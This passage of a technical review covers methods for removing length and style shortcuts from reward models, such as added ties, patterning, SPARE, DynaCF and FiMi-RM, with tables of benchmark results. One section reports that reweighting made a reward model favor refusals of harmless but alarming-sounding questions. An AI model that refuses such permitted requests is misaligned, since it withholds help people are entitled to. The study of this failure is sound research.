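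| Model and task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, hotels | 27.2% | 62.6% | About 82% |
| Qwen3 4B, emojis | 63.4% | 71.1% | About 80% |

The Qwen figures come from a single run. Without ties, Qwen scored only 12.7% on the reversed hotel test and Llama scored 30.5%. On the emoji task, adding all the ties made Llama more robust but lowered its accuracy on ordinary test pairs from 96.1% to 92.6%.

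The study also tested whether a developer can add the ties later. Instead of training a new model, the researchers continued from the one that had already learned the shortcut, with the same number of further training steps. These are the accuracies of the Llama model under the reversed correlation:

| Task and number of ties | New training run | Continued training |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels, 100 ties | 55.9% | 67.3% |
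| Hotels, 2,000 ties | 95.3% | 80.2% |
| Emojis, 100 ties | 50.3% | 61.3% |
| Emojis, 2,000 ties | 75.5% | 66.8% |

With few ties, continuing to train the existing model worked better than training a new one, perhaps because the existing model had already been trained once on every ordinary pair. With many ties, training a new model was clearly better. The two methods differed even more in measured dependence on spurious features. On held-out hotel ties, the mean squared margin was 27.4 before any correction, 32.8 after continued training on all the ties, and 0.5 after training a new model. Extra training tends to enlarge all of a model's margins, so these figures may exaggerate the difference, but the continued model was plainly still using the irrelevant attributes.

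This is some of the most direct evidence that correcting the data first works better than correcting them late, but it doesn't show that the early shortcut was permanent. Each language model run made only one pass over the data, and Moya and colleagues say the comparison doesn't establish that the two models settled in different regions of the loss. In the linear model, both procedures reached the same solution, as the theory requires. In the small reward model, which trained for 20 epochs and was then optimized further, the two procedures' average accuracies under the reversed correlation differed by less than half a point. The order may have mattered for the language models only because training was short.

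### Ties that share the annotators' blind spots

All of this depends on pairs in which the two options are equally good. In the hotel task, a formula determines each hotel's value, and in the emoji task, deleting the diamonds recovers the original response exactly. Nothing guarantees that two options are equally good in natural preference data.

Annotators are the obvious source of ties, but the ties they mark may preserve the bias that ties are meant to remove. If annotators overlook a small error when an answer is a paragraph longer, the pairs they mark as equally good will often match a longer answer with an error against a shorter one without it. A model that learns a margin of zero on such pairs learns the annotators' trade-off between length and accuracy. The theory rules this out by assuming that spurious features do not affect preferences.

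More careful judging would help with some mistakes. If hurried annotators label the ordinary pairs and careful ones approve the ties, the ties can reduce the weight on features that sway only the hurried group, but they can't correct a mistake that both groups make. For example, both groups might find false confidence impressive in an answer to a hard technical question.

A developer can avoid asking for such judgments by editing a response so that only a spurious feature changes. This is fairly easy for a suspected cue such as formatting, but harder for length, because cutting words often cuts information too. Pairs built from responses to other prompts, as in *RRM*, don't require anyone to name the spurious feature. But Moya and colleagues point out that two such responses generally differ in core features as well, so training on them also affects the core weights and falls outside the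 theory. They leave how to construct reliable ties at scale as an open problem.

### Patterning

Patterning changes how much each existing preference pair counts, without adding or removing any. Wang and colleagues used it on a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork dataset. The method diagnoses a finished model, then reweights the data to train a new one from the start.

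The diagnosis begins with measurements the developer wants to change. Wang and colleagues chose the model's average losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. They then generated 400 slightly different versions of the trained model by running a noisy form of gradient descent that stays close to the trained weights. They used these versions to find which training pairs are connected with each split. For example, if versions with a lower loss on a pair also tend to have a lower loss on Hard, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

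The susceptibility expresses this connection as a number. For training pair j and a measurement φ, such as the Hard loss, it is

χⱼ(φ) = −Cov(φ, ℓⱼ − L),

where ℓⱼ is the loss on the pair, L is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the nearby versions of the model. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower φ. Each pair gets three susceptibilities, one per split.

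Next, the developer specifies the desired changes as a target. Wang and colleagues used dμ = (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy, a somewhat lower one on Normal and a lower one on Hard. Raising the Easy loss on purpose looks odd, but a model that scores well on Easy by favoring long responses has to lose some of that accuracy when the bias goes. The weight of each pair is then

ρⱼ = 1 + α·χⱼᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹dμ.

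Here χⱼ contains the pair's three susceptibilities, χ is the matrix of susceptibilities for all pairs, and α, set to 250, controls the strength of the change. A pair gets more weight if its effects match the target and less if they oppose it. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap between the splits, since a pair that lowers the loss on one often lowers it on another. To first order, this reweighting is the smallest total change to the data that moves the three losses in the desired proportions.

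The actual change was too large for the first-order theory to guarantee its success, so that success is an empirical finding. About 5.3% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value.

The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
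|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three measurements | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen measurements | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three measurements, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, about as much as in the best result for SteerRM, which edits a finished model. Accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0 points, and overall accuracy fell by 0.4. The weights correlated with length at only −0.23, so they reflected more than length. Reweighting by length alone, described earlier, lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points in a single run, while patterning lowered it by 1.5.

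### Tracing a side effect to 2,112 pairs

The average hides a serious failure on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. RM-Bench has a subset of these questions, for which answering is correct and refusing is wrong. On the subset's Easy pairs, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Because patterning gives every pair its own weight, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the data. They found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% had negative weights, which trained the new model to prefer the refusal in those pairs. Nearly all came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and involved harmless requests with alarming wording.

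Length explained about 60% of the reduction in weight. A full answer is longer than a one-line refusal, so a correction for length also reduces the weight of pairs that teach a model not to refuse too readily. When the researchers reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and retrained, the 44.1-point fall shrank to 13.3 points. The overall gain on Hard rose slightly to 14.6 points.

They also tried a finer target, with separate Easy, Normal and Hard losses for chat, code, mathematics and each of the two kinds of safety prompt. With these fifteen losses, accuracy on the affected subset fell by only 1.7 points without any special treatment of the refusal pairs. Overall RM-Bench accuracy rose by 1.7 points, but Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points, a smaller gain than with the coarser target.

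Accuracy on RewardBench 2, however, fell by 4.3 points. The finer target reversed the labels of 18.1% of pairs, and so many reversals could easily damage what the model learns about quality. The target may also have fitted the weights to peculiarities of RM-Bench, which was both the target and the main test. RewardBench 2 is only a partial check on this, because the researchers consulted it when they chose their settings.

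### Whether the bias is removed or offset

A fall in accuracy on Easy that matches the gain on Hard doesn't show whether patterning removed the style bias. A model with no style bias should score near the accuracy on Normal, about 70%, on both Easy and Hard, so removing the bias should greatly reduce accuracy on Easy. But a model that favors long responses on some prompts and short ones on others could have the same averages. The results by category for the three-measurement target are more informative.

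| Category | Easy before | Easy after | Hard before | Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 65.5 | 29.9 | 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 | 73.2 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 | 77.3 | 21.4 | 35.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 | 92.8 | 96.9 | 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 | 52.2 | 74.9 | 89.1 |

The bias is unchanged in code and smaller but still large in mathematics. It has reversed on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the model now does far better when the right answer has the plainer style. These opposite biases at least partly cancel in the benchmark average.

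Chat looks like the clearest success because the gap between Easy and Hard has vanished, but accuracy on both is about 66%, well below the 74.3% on Normal. Style may still be raising scores on some prompts and lowering them on others, or comparing answers in different styles may be harder even for an unbiased model. The finer target avoids the reversal but leaves much more of the original bias in chat, where accuracy is 88.5% on Easy and 42.0% on Hard.

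Accuracy on Normal also changed little, falling by 1.5 points with three measurements and rising by 0.6 with fifteen, so the reweighted models were not noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the styles matched. Patterning reduced a competing influence on the score, but there is little sign that it helped the model learn more about correctness. One might expect that improvement if the shortcut had been limiting the gradient available for learning the core feature.

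### Reusing the weights for other models

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and every new target requires another full training run. The cost would be easier to justify if a developer could reuse the weights. Wang and colleagues therefore trained three other reward models with the weights from Gemma 2 9B, without computing new susceptibilities. These are the changes in percentage points for the three-measurement target:

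| Base model | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |

Within the Gemma family, the weights worked almost as well on other models as on the original. A developer could therefore diagnose a small model and correct the data for a larger one before training it. For Llama, the gain on Hard was less than twice its standard error of 1.6 points. Llama had learned a similar style bias from the same data, so the pairs that matter most for the bias may depend on the base model.

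## Intervening during training, early or late

A developer who chooses weights or extra pairs before training can't base them on what that particular model will learn. The developer can also change the data, the loss or the weight of each pair during training, but by then the model may already have learned the shortcut. In the convex two-feature example, intervening late does no lasting harm if enough training follows. Late intervention can have lasting effects in deep networks. The best-known evidence for this comes from image classifiers trained on degraded images for part of the run.

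### Critical learning periods in image classifiers

Cataracts in infancy can permanently reduce vision if doctors remove them too late. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For the first t₀ epochs, they blurred every image by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. The network then trained on sharp images for 160 more epochs, whatever the value of t₀.

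If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the finished network made up to three times as many errors as one that had seen only sharp images. To find the most sensitive period, the researchers also blurred the images for 40 epochs and varied the starting point. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising fast. Blur that began later had little or no effect.

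The lasting damage also depended on the kind of degradation. Networks recovered quickly after training on upside-down images or randomly permuted labels. Replacing the images with pure noise did some lasting harm, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues attribute this difference to the network adapting to the lack of fine detail in blurred images, whereas noise carries no information about real images. Adding layers increased the damage, as it did in the linear networks of Kleinman and colleagues. Stronger weight decay made the critical period longer and less sharp.

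Achille and colleagues also measured the Fisher information of the weights, which is high when small changes to the weights would greatly change the predictions. It rose steeply early in training and then fell, even while accuracy was still slowly improving, and the network's sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. Training on blurred images concentrated the information in the top layer. When the blur ended early, much of the information moved back to the intermediate layers, but when it ended late, the distribution hardly changed.

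Shortcuts in preference data differ from blur because blur removes detail that the network needs, while preference pairs contain evidence of both length and correctness from the first batch. Permuted labels may be the better comparison for a new reward head, since recovering from them mainly requires the network to use its features differently, and that recovery was quick. A pretrained language model has also finished its early phase of learning long before it is trained on preference pairs.

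### Raising the learning rate after a late correction

Even in image classifiers, the damage may be less permanent than it first appeared. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) repeated the main experiment with a ResNet-18. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs of degraded images it was about 0.005. A network that received sharp images late therefore also learned from them in much smaller steps.

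When Pawlak reset the learning rate to 0.1 at the switch to sharp images, the gap in final accuracy almost closed. In a related experiment, training the network on only 1,000 images (2% of the dataset) before training on the rest also lowered its final accuracy, and resetting the learning rate removed that drop completely. Higher restart learning rates gave better results in both experiments.

Achille and colleagues had also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, so a shrinking rate can't be the whole cause. But a constant rate may still be too low for the network to leave the solution it found first. Whether early damage lasts depends partly on how the network is trained later.

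In a variation that comes closer to a shortcut, Pawlak degraded the images of only some classes, which made image quality a cue for the label during the first phase. When he degraded five of the ten classes, the finished network often confused those five with the other five, but it did not confuse the always-clean classes with one another. Perhaps the network had separated the two groups by image quality and so learned little about their other differences. Resetting the learning rate helped less here, and the problem was harder to notice because overall accuracy could stay high.

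Learning rates also usually fall during reward model training, which puts late corrections at a disadvantage. Suppose the rate falls linearly to zero, and we measure training time as steps multiplied by learning rate, as in the two-feature example. A correction that starts halfway through the steps then has only a quarter of the total training time left.

Moya and colleagues added ties to language models that had already learned a shortcut. With many ties, a new run worked much better than continued training. Pawlak's result suggests testing whether a higher learning rate in the continued run would narrow that difference.

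### Using an early checkpoint to find conflict examples

A shortcut that forms early can also be useful, because an early checkpoint's mistakes may reveal which training examples contradict the shortcut. Just Train Twice (JTT), a method for classifiers, trains a network for a few epochs, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a new network on a dataset that repeats those examples many times. Learning from Failure instead trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased network.

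Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analysed when this should work and proposed a method called SPARE. Their theory concerns a two-layer network trained on squared error, with two classes. Each input is the sum of a core feature of strength a, a spurious feature of strength b, and noise. Early in training the network is almost linear, and the two features contribute to its output in proportion to

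core: a² · n_c / n

spurious: b² · (n_cs − n_c's) / n.

Here n is the number of examples, n_c the number in the class, n_cs the number in the class with the spurious feature, and n_c's the number in the other class with it. Both contributions grow linearly with training time. The two-feature reward model follows the same rule at the start of training.

The Waterbirds dataset illustrates the formula. Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. If bird and background were equally strong features, a land background would contribute (3,498 − 56)/3,682 = 93% as much as the landbird itself. If the background were 1.5 times as strong as the bird, it would contribute 2.1 times as much as the landbird.

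Within a class, the core feature contributes the same amount to the output for every example, so most of the difference in output comes from the spurious feature. Yang and colleagues prove that a threshold shared by the class then separates the outputs of nearly all majority-group examples, which have the usual spurious feature, from those of nearly all examples with the other class's spurious feature. The distance between the groups is proportional to b²(K − k)/n, where K is the size of the smallest majority group and k is the size of the largest minority group. If this distance is small, noise in the inputs can still blur the boundary.

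SPARE uses this separation. It trains the network for one or two epochs, clusters the outputs within each class, and samples more often from the small clusters for the rest of training. Each example's sampling weight is the inverse of its cluster's size, raised to a power. If two clusters have 900 and 100 examples, the small one supplies half the samples at a power of 1 and 90% at a power of 2. Yang and colleagues used higher powers when the clusters were less distinct.

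The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group in four image datasets. CelebA contains the celebrity photographs described earlier, with gender as the spurious feature. UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car. The Group DRO method requires the true group of every training image, so its results show what accuracy can be achieved with good group information.

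| Method | Colored digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 0.0% | 78.0% | 77.2% | 34.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 83.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 75.2% |

On Waterbirds, SPARE took 1 hour 16 minutes in total, against 1 hour 12 minutes for ordinary training and just over 9 hours for JTT. JTT is slow because it repeats some examples many times. On CelebA, it repeats about a tenth of the images 50 times, making the training set roughly six times as large.

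In all of these datasets except CelebA, the spurious features match the label in about 95% of examples or more. This suits the method well because, with two classes of equal size, K − k is then around 90% of a class. If 60% of preference pairs are aligned, as is typical for length, K − k is only 20%, and noise could easily merge the clusters.

### Choosing the checkpoint too early or too late

The two-feature reward model shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. These are its margins for each kind of pair, where pairs with a worse chosen response count as mislabeled:

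| Chosen response | Share of pairs | Time 0.25 | Time 2 | Time 6.6 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better and longer | 72% | 0.60 | 1.69 | 2.26 | 3.58 |
| Worse but longer | 8% | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Better but shorter | 18% | −0.42 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Worse and shorter | 2% | −0.60 | −1.69 | −2.26 | −3.58 |

At time 0.25 or 2, the model misranks exactly the pairs with a shorter chosen response. Most of these are correctly labeled, so repeating them would add useful evidence against the shortcut. At time 6.6, correctly labeled conflict pairs and mislabeled aligned pairs have the same margin, so clustering by margin could not separate them. By the end, the model misranks only mislabeled pairs, so applying JTT to the finished model would repeat only those pairs.

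A checkpoint can also come too early. At time 0 every margin in this idealized model is zero, and in a real model the random starting weights would determine the ranking. The useful period lies between these extremes, and its length depends on how much faster the model learns the shortcut.

An experiment on UrbanCars shows how sensitive JTT is to when it collects the network's mistakes. Yang and colleagues compared collecting them after one epoch and after two, and measured how many points of accuracy the final network lost when the usual cues were missing.

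| Method and checkpoint | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, epoch 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, epoch 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| SPARE, epoch 2 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

One more epoch made JTT much worse on unusual backgrounds and better on unusual objects. The mistakes at any checkpoint reflect whichever cue the network relies on most then, so correcting them can leave the other cue in place. SPARE avoided most of this problem by dividing each class into clusters instead of sorting examples by whether the network got them right.

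The best time also depends on pretraining. Yang and colleagues trained a network from scratch on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, and inspected clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. They found that the network associated green leaves with insects and so mistook many frogs for insects. SPARE raised accuracy on the worst group from 80.8% to 92.3%, and the choice among the four epochs made little difference. They note that the clusters form sooner in pretrained networks, where one or two epochs were enough.

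Even one epoch may be too late for a reward model. An epoch of Waterbirds is only about 37 batches, but the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on Skywork data needed about 4,800 steps per epoch, so a developer would have to look for the clusters within the first epoch. Label noise is another risk. Yang and colleagues found that giving too much weight to misclassified images lowered accuracy on Restricted ImageNet, and preference data contain many more errors than most image datasets.

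### Reweighting pairs as the model changes

DynaCF, introduced earlier, measures throughout training how much each pair's margin depends on surface features, and gives less weight to pairs that depend on them strongly. It therefore doesn't require choosing one checkpoint. Unlike the methods above, it was designed for reward models and tested on them.

Liu and colleagues first prepare several rewrites of each chosen response, using fixed rules instead of a language model. For ordinary conversation, the rules remove Markdown, repeated sentences, filler and flattering or formulaic phrases. They shorten a response only if it is much longer than the rejected one. For mathematics, the rules leave equations and reasoning steps unchanged, and for code they leave the program unchanged. In both cases, they keep every number. A filter then rejects any rewrite whose token overlap with the original is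 below 55% in conversation, 75% in code or 85% in mathematics.

Let m be the pair's margin and m′ₖ its margin when rewrite k replaces the chosen response. With K valid rewrites, the sensitivity score is

s = (1/K) Σ |m − m′ₖ| + μ · (1/K) Σ Fₖ,

where Fₖ is 1 if m′ₖ is negative and 0 otherwise, and μ sets how much such reversals count. The pair's Bradley–Terry loss is then multiplied by the weight

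w = max(0.1, 1 − γs),

with γ = 1 in the main experiments. Suppose a pair has a margin of 1.2 and two rewrites reduce it to 1.0 and 0.7. The average change is 0.35 and neither margin is negative, so the weight is 0.65. If the rewrites changed the margin by 0.9 or more on average, the weight would be at its minimum of 0.1. Pairs without a valid rewrite keep their full weight.

The formula has two weaknesses. Fₖ is 1 whenever the rewritten response scores below the rejected one, even if the original response already did. A correctly labeled conflict pair that the model misranks can therefore lose weight even when the rewrites barely change its margin, and these pairs contain the most evidence against the shortcut. The score s is also in units of reward, so as margins grow during training, the same relative dependence on style produces a larger s and a stronger correction.

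Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for one pass over HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. They used the ordinary loss for the first 5% of steps, then began reweighting.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
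| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 |

Hard accuracy rose while Easy accuracy stayed the same, unlike in patterning, where a gain on one came with a loss on the other. Accuracy on Normal, where style cannot help, also rose, so the models seem to have become better at judging content. They still relied heavily on style, as the 4B model's gap between Easy and Hard accuracy fell only from 50.0 to 41.1 points. Scoring the rewrites increased training compute by about 12%.

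Overall RM-Bench accuracy was 73.1 when the rewrites served only to set the weights. Also using them as training pairs lowered it to 72.6 with a small extra loss on those pairs and to 71.8 with a larger one.

### Stale scores and late starts

A table in the DynaCF experiments is relevant to when to intervene, but it may not settle the question. Liu and colleagues varied how often they recomputed the sensitivity scores for Qwen3-4B, using intervals that appear to be fractions of the training run.

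| When the scores were computed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Once, before training | 88.7 | 72.1 | 38.5 |
| Once, after the warm-up | 90.0 | 73.2 | 40.2 |
| At intervals of 0.20 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 44.1 |
| At intervals of 0.10 | 90.8 | 76.1 | 46.3 |
| At intervals of 0.05 | 91.0 | 77.2 | 48.4 |
| Throughout training | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |

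Scores computed before training made the model worse than no correction. This doesn't show that intervening early is harmful, because the rows differ in how up to date the scores were. Before training, a new reward head is randomly initialized, so a change in margin doesn't indicate which surface features the model will come to favor. Liu and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the decision boundary has not yet formed. Weights based on such scores are close to arbitrary and would be a poor guide at any stage of training.

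The result for scores computed once after the warm-up is harder to interpret. If the model had settled on its shortcuts within the first 5% of training, those scores should still have been useful later. They weren't, perhaps because the pairs most affected by style kept changing. Margins may also have been too small at that point, which would make the scores small and leave most pairs with nearly their full weight for the rest of the run. That would fit the Hard accuracy, which was only 1.1 points below that of ordinary training.

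A separate experiment did vary the starting time. The reweighting used current scores in every case but began after different shares of the run.

| Reweighting begins after | RM-Bench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 72.0 | 84.9 | 65.2 |
| 2.5% | 72.7 | 85.2 | 65.7 |
| 5% | 73.1 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| 10% | 72.4 | 85.0 | 65.4 |
| Never | 69.0 | 83.2 | 63.5 |

Intervening immediately gave about three quarters of the best gain on RM-Bench, and every starting time was far better than not intervening. Results for the different starting times vary by at most 1.1 points, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so the apparent advantage of starting at 5% could be due to chance. The steady rise in Hard accuracy with fresher scores is less likely to be chance, but it too comes from a single base model and dataset. No run started later than 10%,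 so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer noticed the bias halfway through training.

### Training a separate part to absorb the shortcut

The methods so far change how much each example counts. Another approach adds a component that learns the shortcut, so that the part the developer keeps is less likely to learn it. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) did this for length in *Loose lips sink ships*, using a product of experts, which multiplies the probabilities predicted by two models.

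The main expert was a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The bias expert was a language model with 560 million parameters, trained at a higher learning rate. The researchers added random noise to its input so that it could learn little about meaning. They trained both experts together from the first step, then discarded the bias expert, so only the main expert scored responses during RLHF.

For a choice between two responses, multiplying the experts' probabilities is equivalent to adding their margins. The gradient on the main expert is therefore scaled by σ(−(m₁ + m₂)), where m₁ is its own margin and m₂ is the bias expert's. If the main expert's margin is zero, this factor is 0.5 without the bias expert. It falls to 0.12 on an aligned pair where length gives the bias expert a margin of 2, and rises to 0.88 on a conflict pair where that margin is −2, so the main expert learns mostly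 from conflict pairs. A shortcut deprives a core feature of gradient by the same mechanism, but here the main expert's shortcut is what loses gradient.

This works only if the bias expert learns length first. Any split of the length weight between the two experts fits the data equally well, as in the two-pathway networks of Kleinman and colleagues, so the final split depends on how training proceeds. In a linear model that starts from zero, both experts get the same gradient on length, so they split the weight in proportion to their learning rates. Shen and colleagues used rates of 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the bias expert and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the main one, which in the linear model would leave the main expert with 38% of the length weight.

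Shen and colleagues' reward models kept much of their length bias. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a model built on BLOOMZ, from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA, and from 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca. With Alpaca, answers after RLHF had an average length of 586, compared with 689 for the ordinary reward model. Human judges gave the policy trained with the new reward model a score of 57% against the one trained with the ordinary model, counting ties as half. Shen and colleagues say that the method reduces length bias without necessarily eliminating it.

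ODIN, a 2024 method, trains a reward model with two heads on the same network, one for length and one for quality. It uses the correlation between score and length to separate length from quality from the start of reward model training.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, handle several shortcuts at once, such as length, tone and sycophancy. They describe each response by a set of shortcut features, measured by simple rules or by a language model, and compute how similar the two responses in a pair are:

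k = Σⱼ αⱼ exp(−‖Φⱼ(chosen) − Φⱼ(rejected)‖² / ωⱼ²).

Φⱼ describes the response with respect to shortcut j, ωⱼ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the weights αⱼ sum to 1. The value of k is 1 when the responses match on every shortcut and near 0 when they differ greatly. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(m − λ₁k), plus a penalty on the squared correlation between scores and shortcut features within each batch.

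Subtracting λ₁k requires a larger margin on pairs whose responses share a style. With λ₁ = 1 and a margin of zero, a pair with perfectly matched styles has a gradient factor of 0.73, while a pair with very different styles has the usual 0.5. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which style cannot explain the label. Both terms are in a single loss, so the correction applies from the start of training, before the shortcut forms. Ye and colleagues report higher accuracy on several kinds of preference data that differ from the training data, and policies that rely less on shortcuts.

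### A correction that starts late in the run

FiMi-RM, by contrast, lets the shortcut form on purpose. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that the relation between length and reward is not a straight line, so a method should measure its shape before removing it. They divided a single pass over 30,000 preference pairs into three stages:

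| Stage | Steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 480 | The reward model trains with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. |
| Fitting | 240 | A tiny network learns to predict the reward model's scores from length alone. |
| Debiasing | 218 | The two networks take turns training, eight steps at a time. |

During its turns in the last stage, the reward model minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss plus the absolute correlation between its scores and the tiny network's predictions. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly.

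The correction starts after 720 of 938 steps, when more than three quarters of the run is over, and the reward model gets only about 110 updates after that. If a length bias became permanent early in training, this should do little. These are the accuracies on held-out aligned and conflict pairs, with ODIN for comparison:

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, aligned | Qwen2.5-7B, conflict | Gemma 2 9B, aligned | Gemma 2 9B, conflict |
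|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The gap between aligned and conflict pairs fell from 23.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen and from 33.2 to 2.7 for Gemma. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 69.8% against 70.1% for Qwen and 67.3% against 66.4% for Gemma. The FiMi-RM reward model had about 590 updates in total and the ordinary one had 938, so shorter training may explain part of the difference. Still, a brief correction near the end removed most of the measured gap in two fully pretrained language models, which is strong evidence against a short critical period for length.

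FiMi-RM also reduced the bias's effect on policies. When Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen policy by reinforcement learning, its length-adjusted win rate was 67.4% with FiMi-RM, compared with 58.8% with the ordinary reward model. Its answers averaged 999 characters instead of 1,285.

Zhao and colleagues also tried optimizing everything together from the beginning. When they used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers, the adjusted win rate was 71.5% for joint training and 72.6% for the three stages. They attribute the difference to fitting the bias accurately before removing it. On this evidence, starting late does no harm but helps very little. The 1.1-point gain is about as large as a discrepancy within the paper, where the ordinary model scores 69.3% in this comparison and 68.3% in another part, under what appear to be the same conditions.

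ODIN, FiMi-RM and the batch penalty of Ye and colleagues all push the correlation between score and length toward zero, so they can overcorrect, just as balancing the data by length can. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons. In the version of the two-feature example where the better response is usually longer, length would have to contribute −1.65 to the margin to bring the correlation to zero. The model would then give the shorter of two equally good responses an 84% chance of winning.

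## Correcting a reward model after training

FiMi-RM removed most of a length bias with about 110 updates near the end of a run. A developer may also want to correct a reward model whose training has already finished. Such a correction can work only if the network's representation h contains the core feature, even if that feature has little effect on the score. Changing the reward head's weights w can change how much the score depends on what h contains, but it can't add anything to h.

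The two-feature reward model meets this condition. At time 2, length contributes 1.19 to the margin and correctness contributes 0.50. If a developer stops training there and sets the weight on length to zero, accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. In the version where the chosen response is better in only 75% of pairs, the same edit lowers accuracy from 80% to 75% on data like the training set, because length was the more reliable cue there, so a successful repair can lower accuracy on an ordinary test set.

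In real networks, the two features may overlap. Suppose correctness and length correspond to two unit vectors in h, with cosine ρ between them. Deleting the length vector removes length's contribution, but it also lowers correctness's contribution by ρ times length's contribution. At time 2, a cosine of 0.42 would cancel correctness entirely. Retraining the reward head avoids this because it can set the two contributions independently as long as the vectors differ, but it needs labeled examples in which the two features conflict.

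### Retraining the last layer of a classifier

The best evidence that biased networks often meet the condition comes from image and text classifiers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% on images of birds against plain gray, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on gray backgrounds. When the background matched the bird in every training image, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94% on the gray images. The network started from ImageNet weights, which probably supplied much of what it needed to recognize birds.

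The repair replaces the last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The table compares this with ordinary training and with Group DRO, which uses group labels throughout training. In the two text datasets, both classified by BERT, the spurious features are negation words (MultiNLI) and mentions of demographic groups such as Muslims or women (CivilComments).

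| Dataset | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: new last layer | Worst group: Group DRO | Mean: ordinary | Mean: new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

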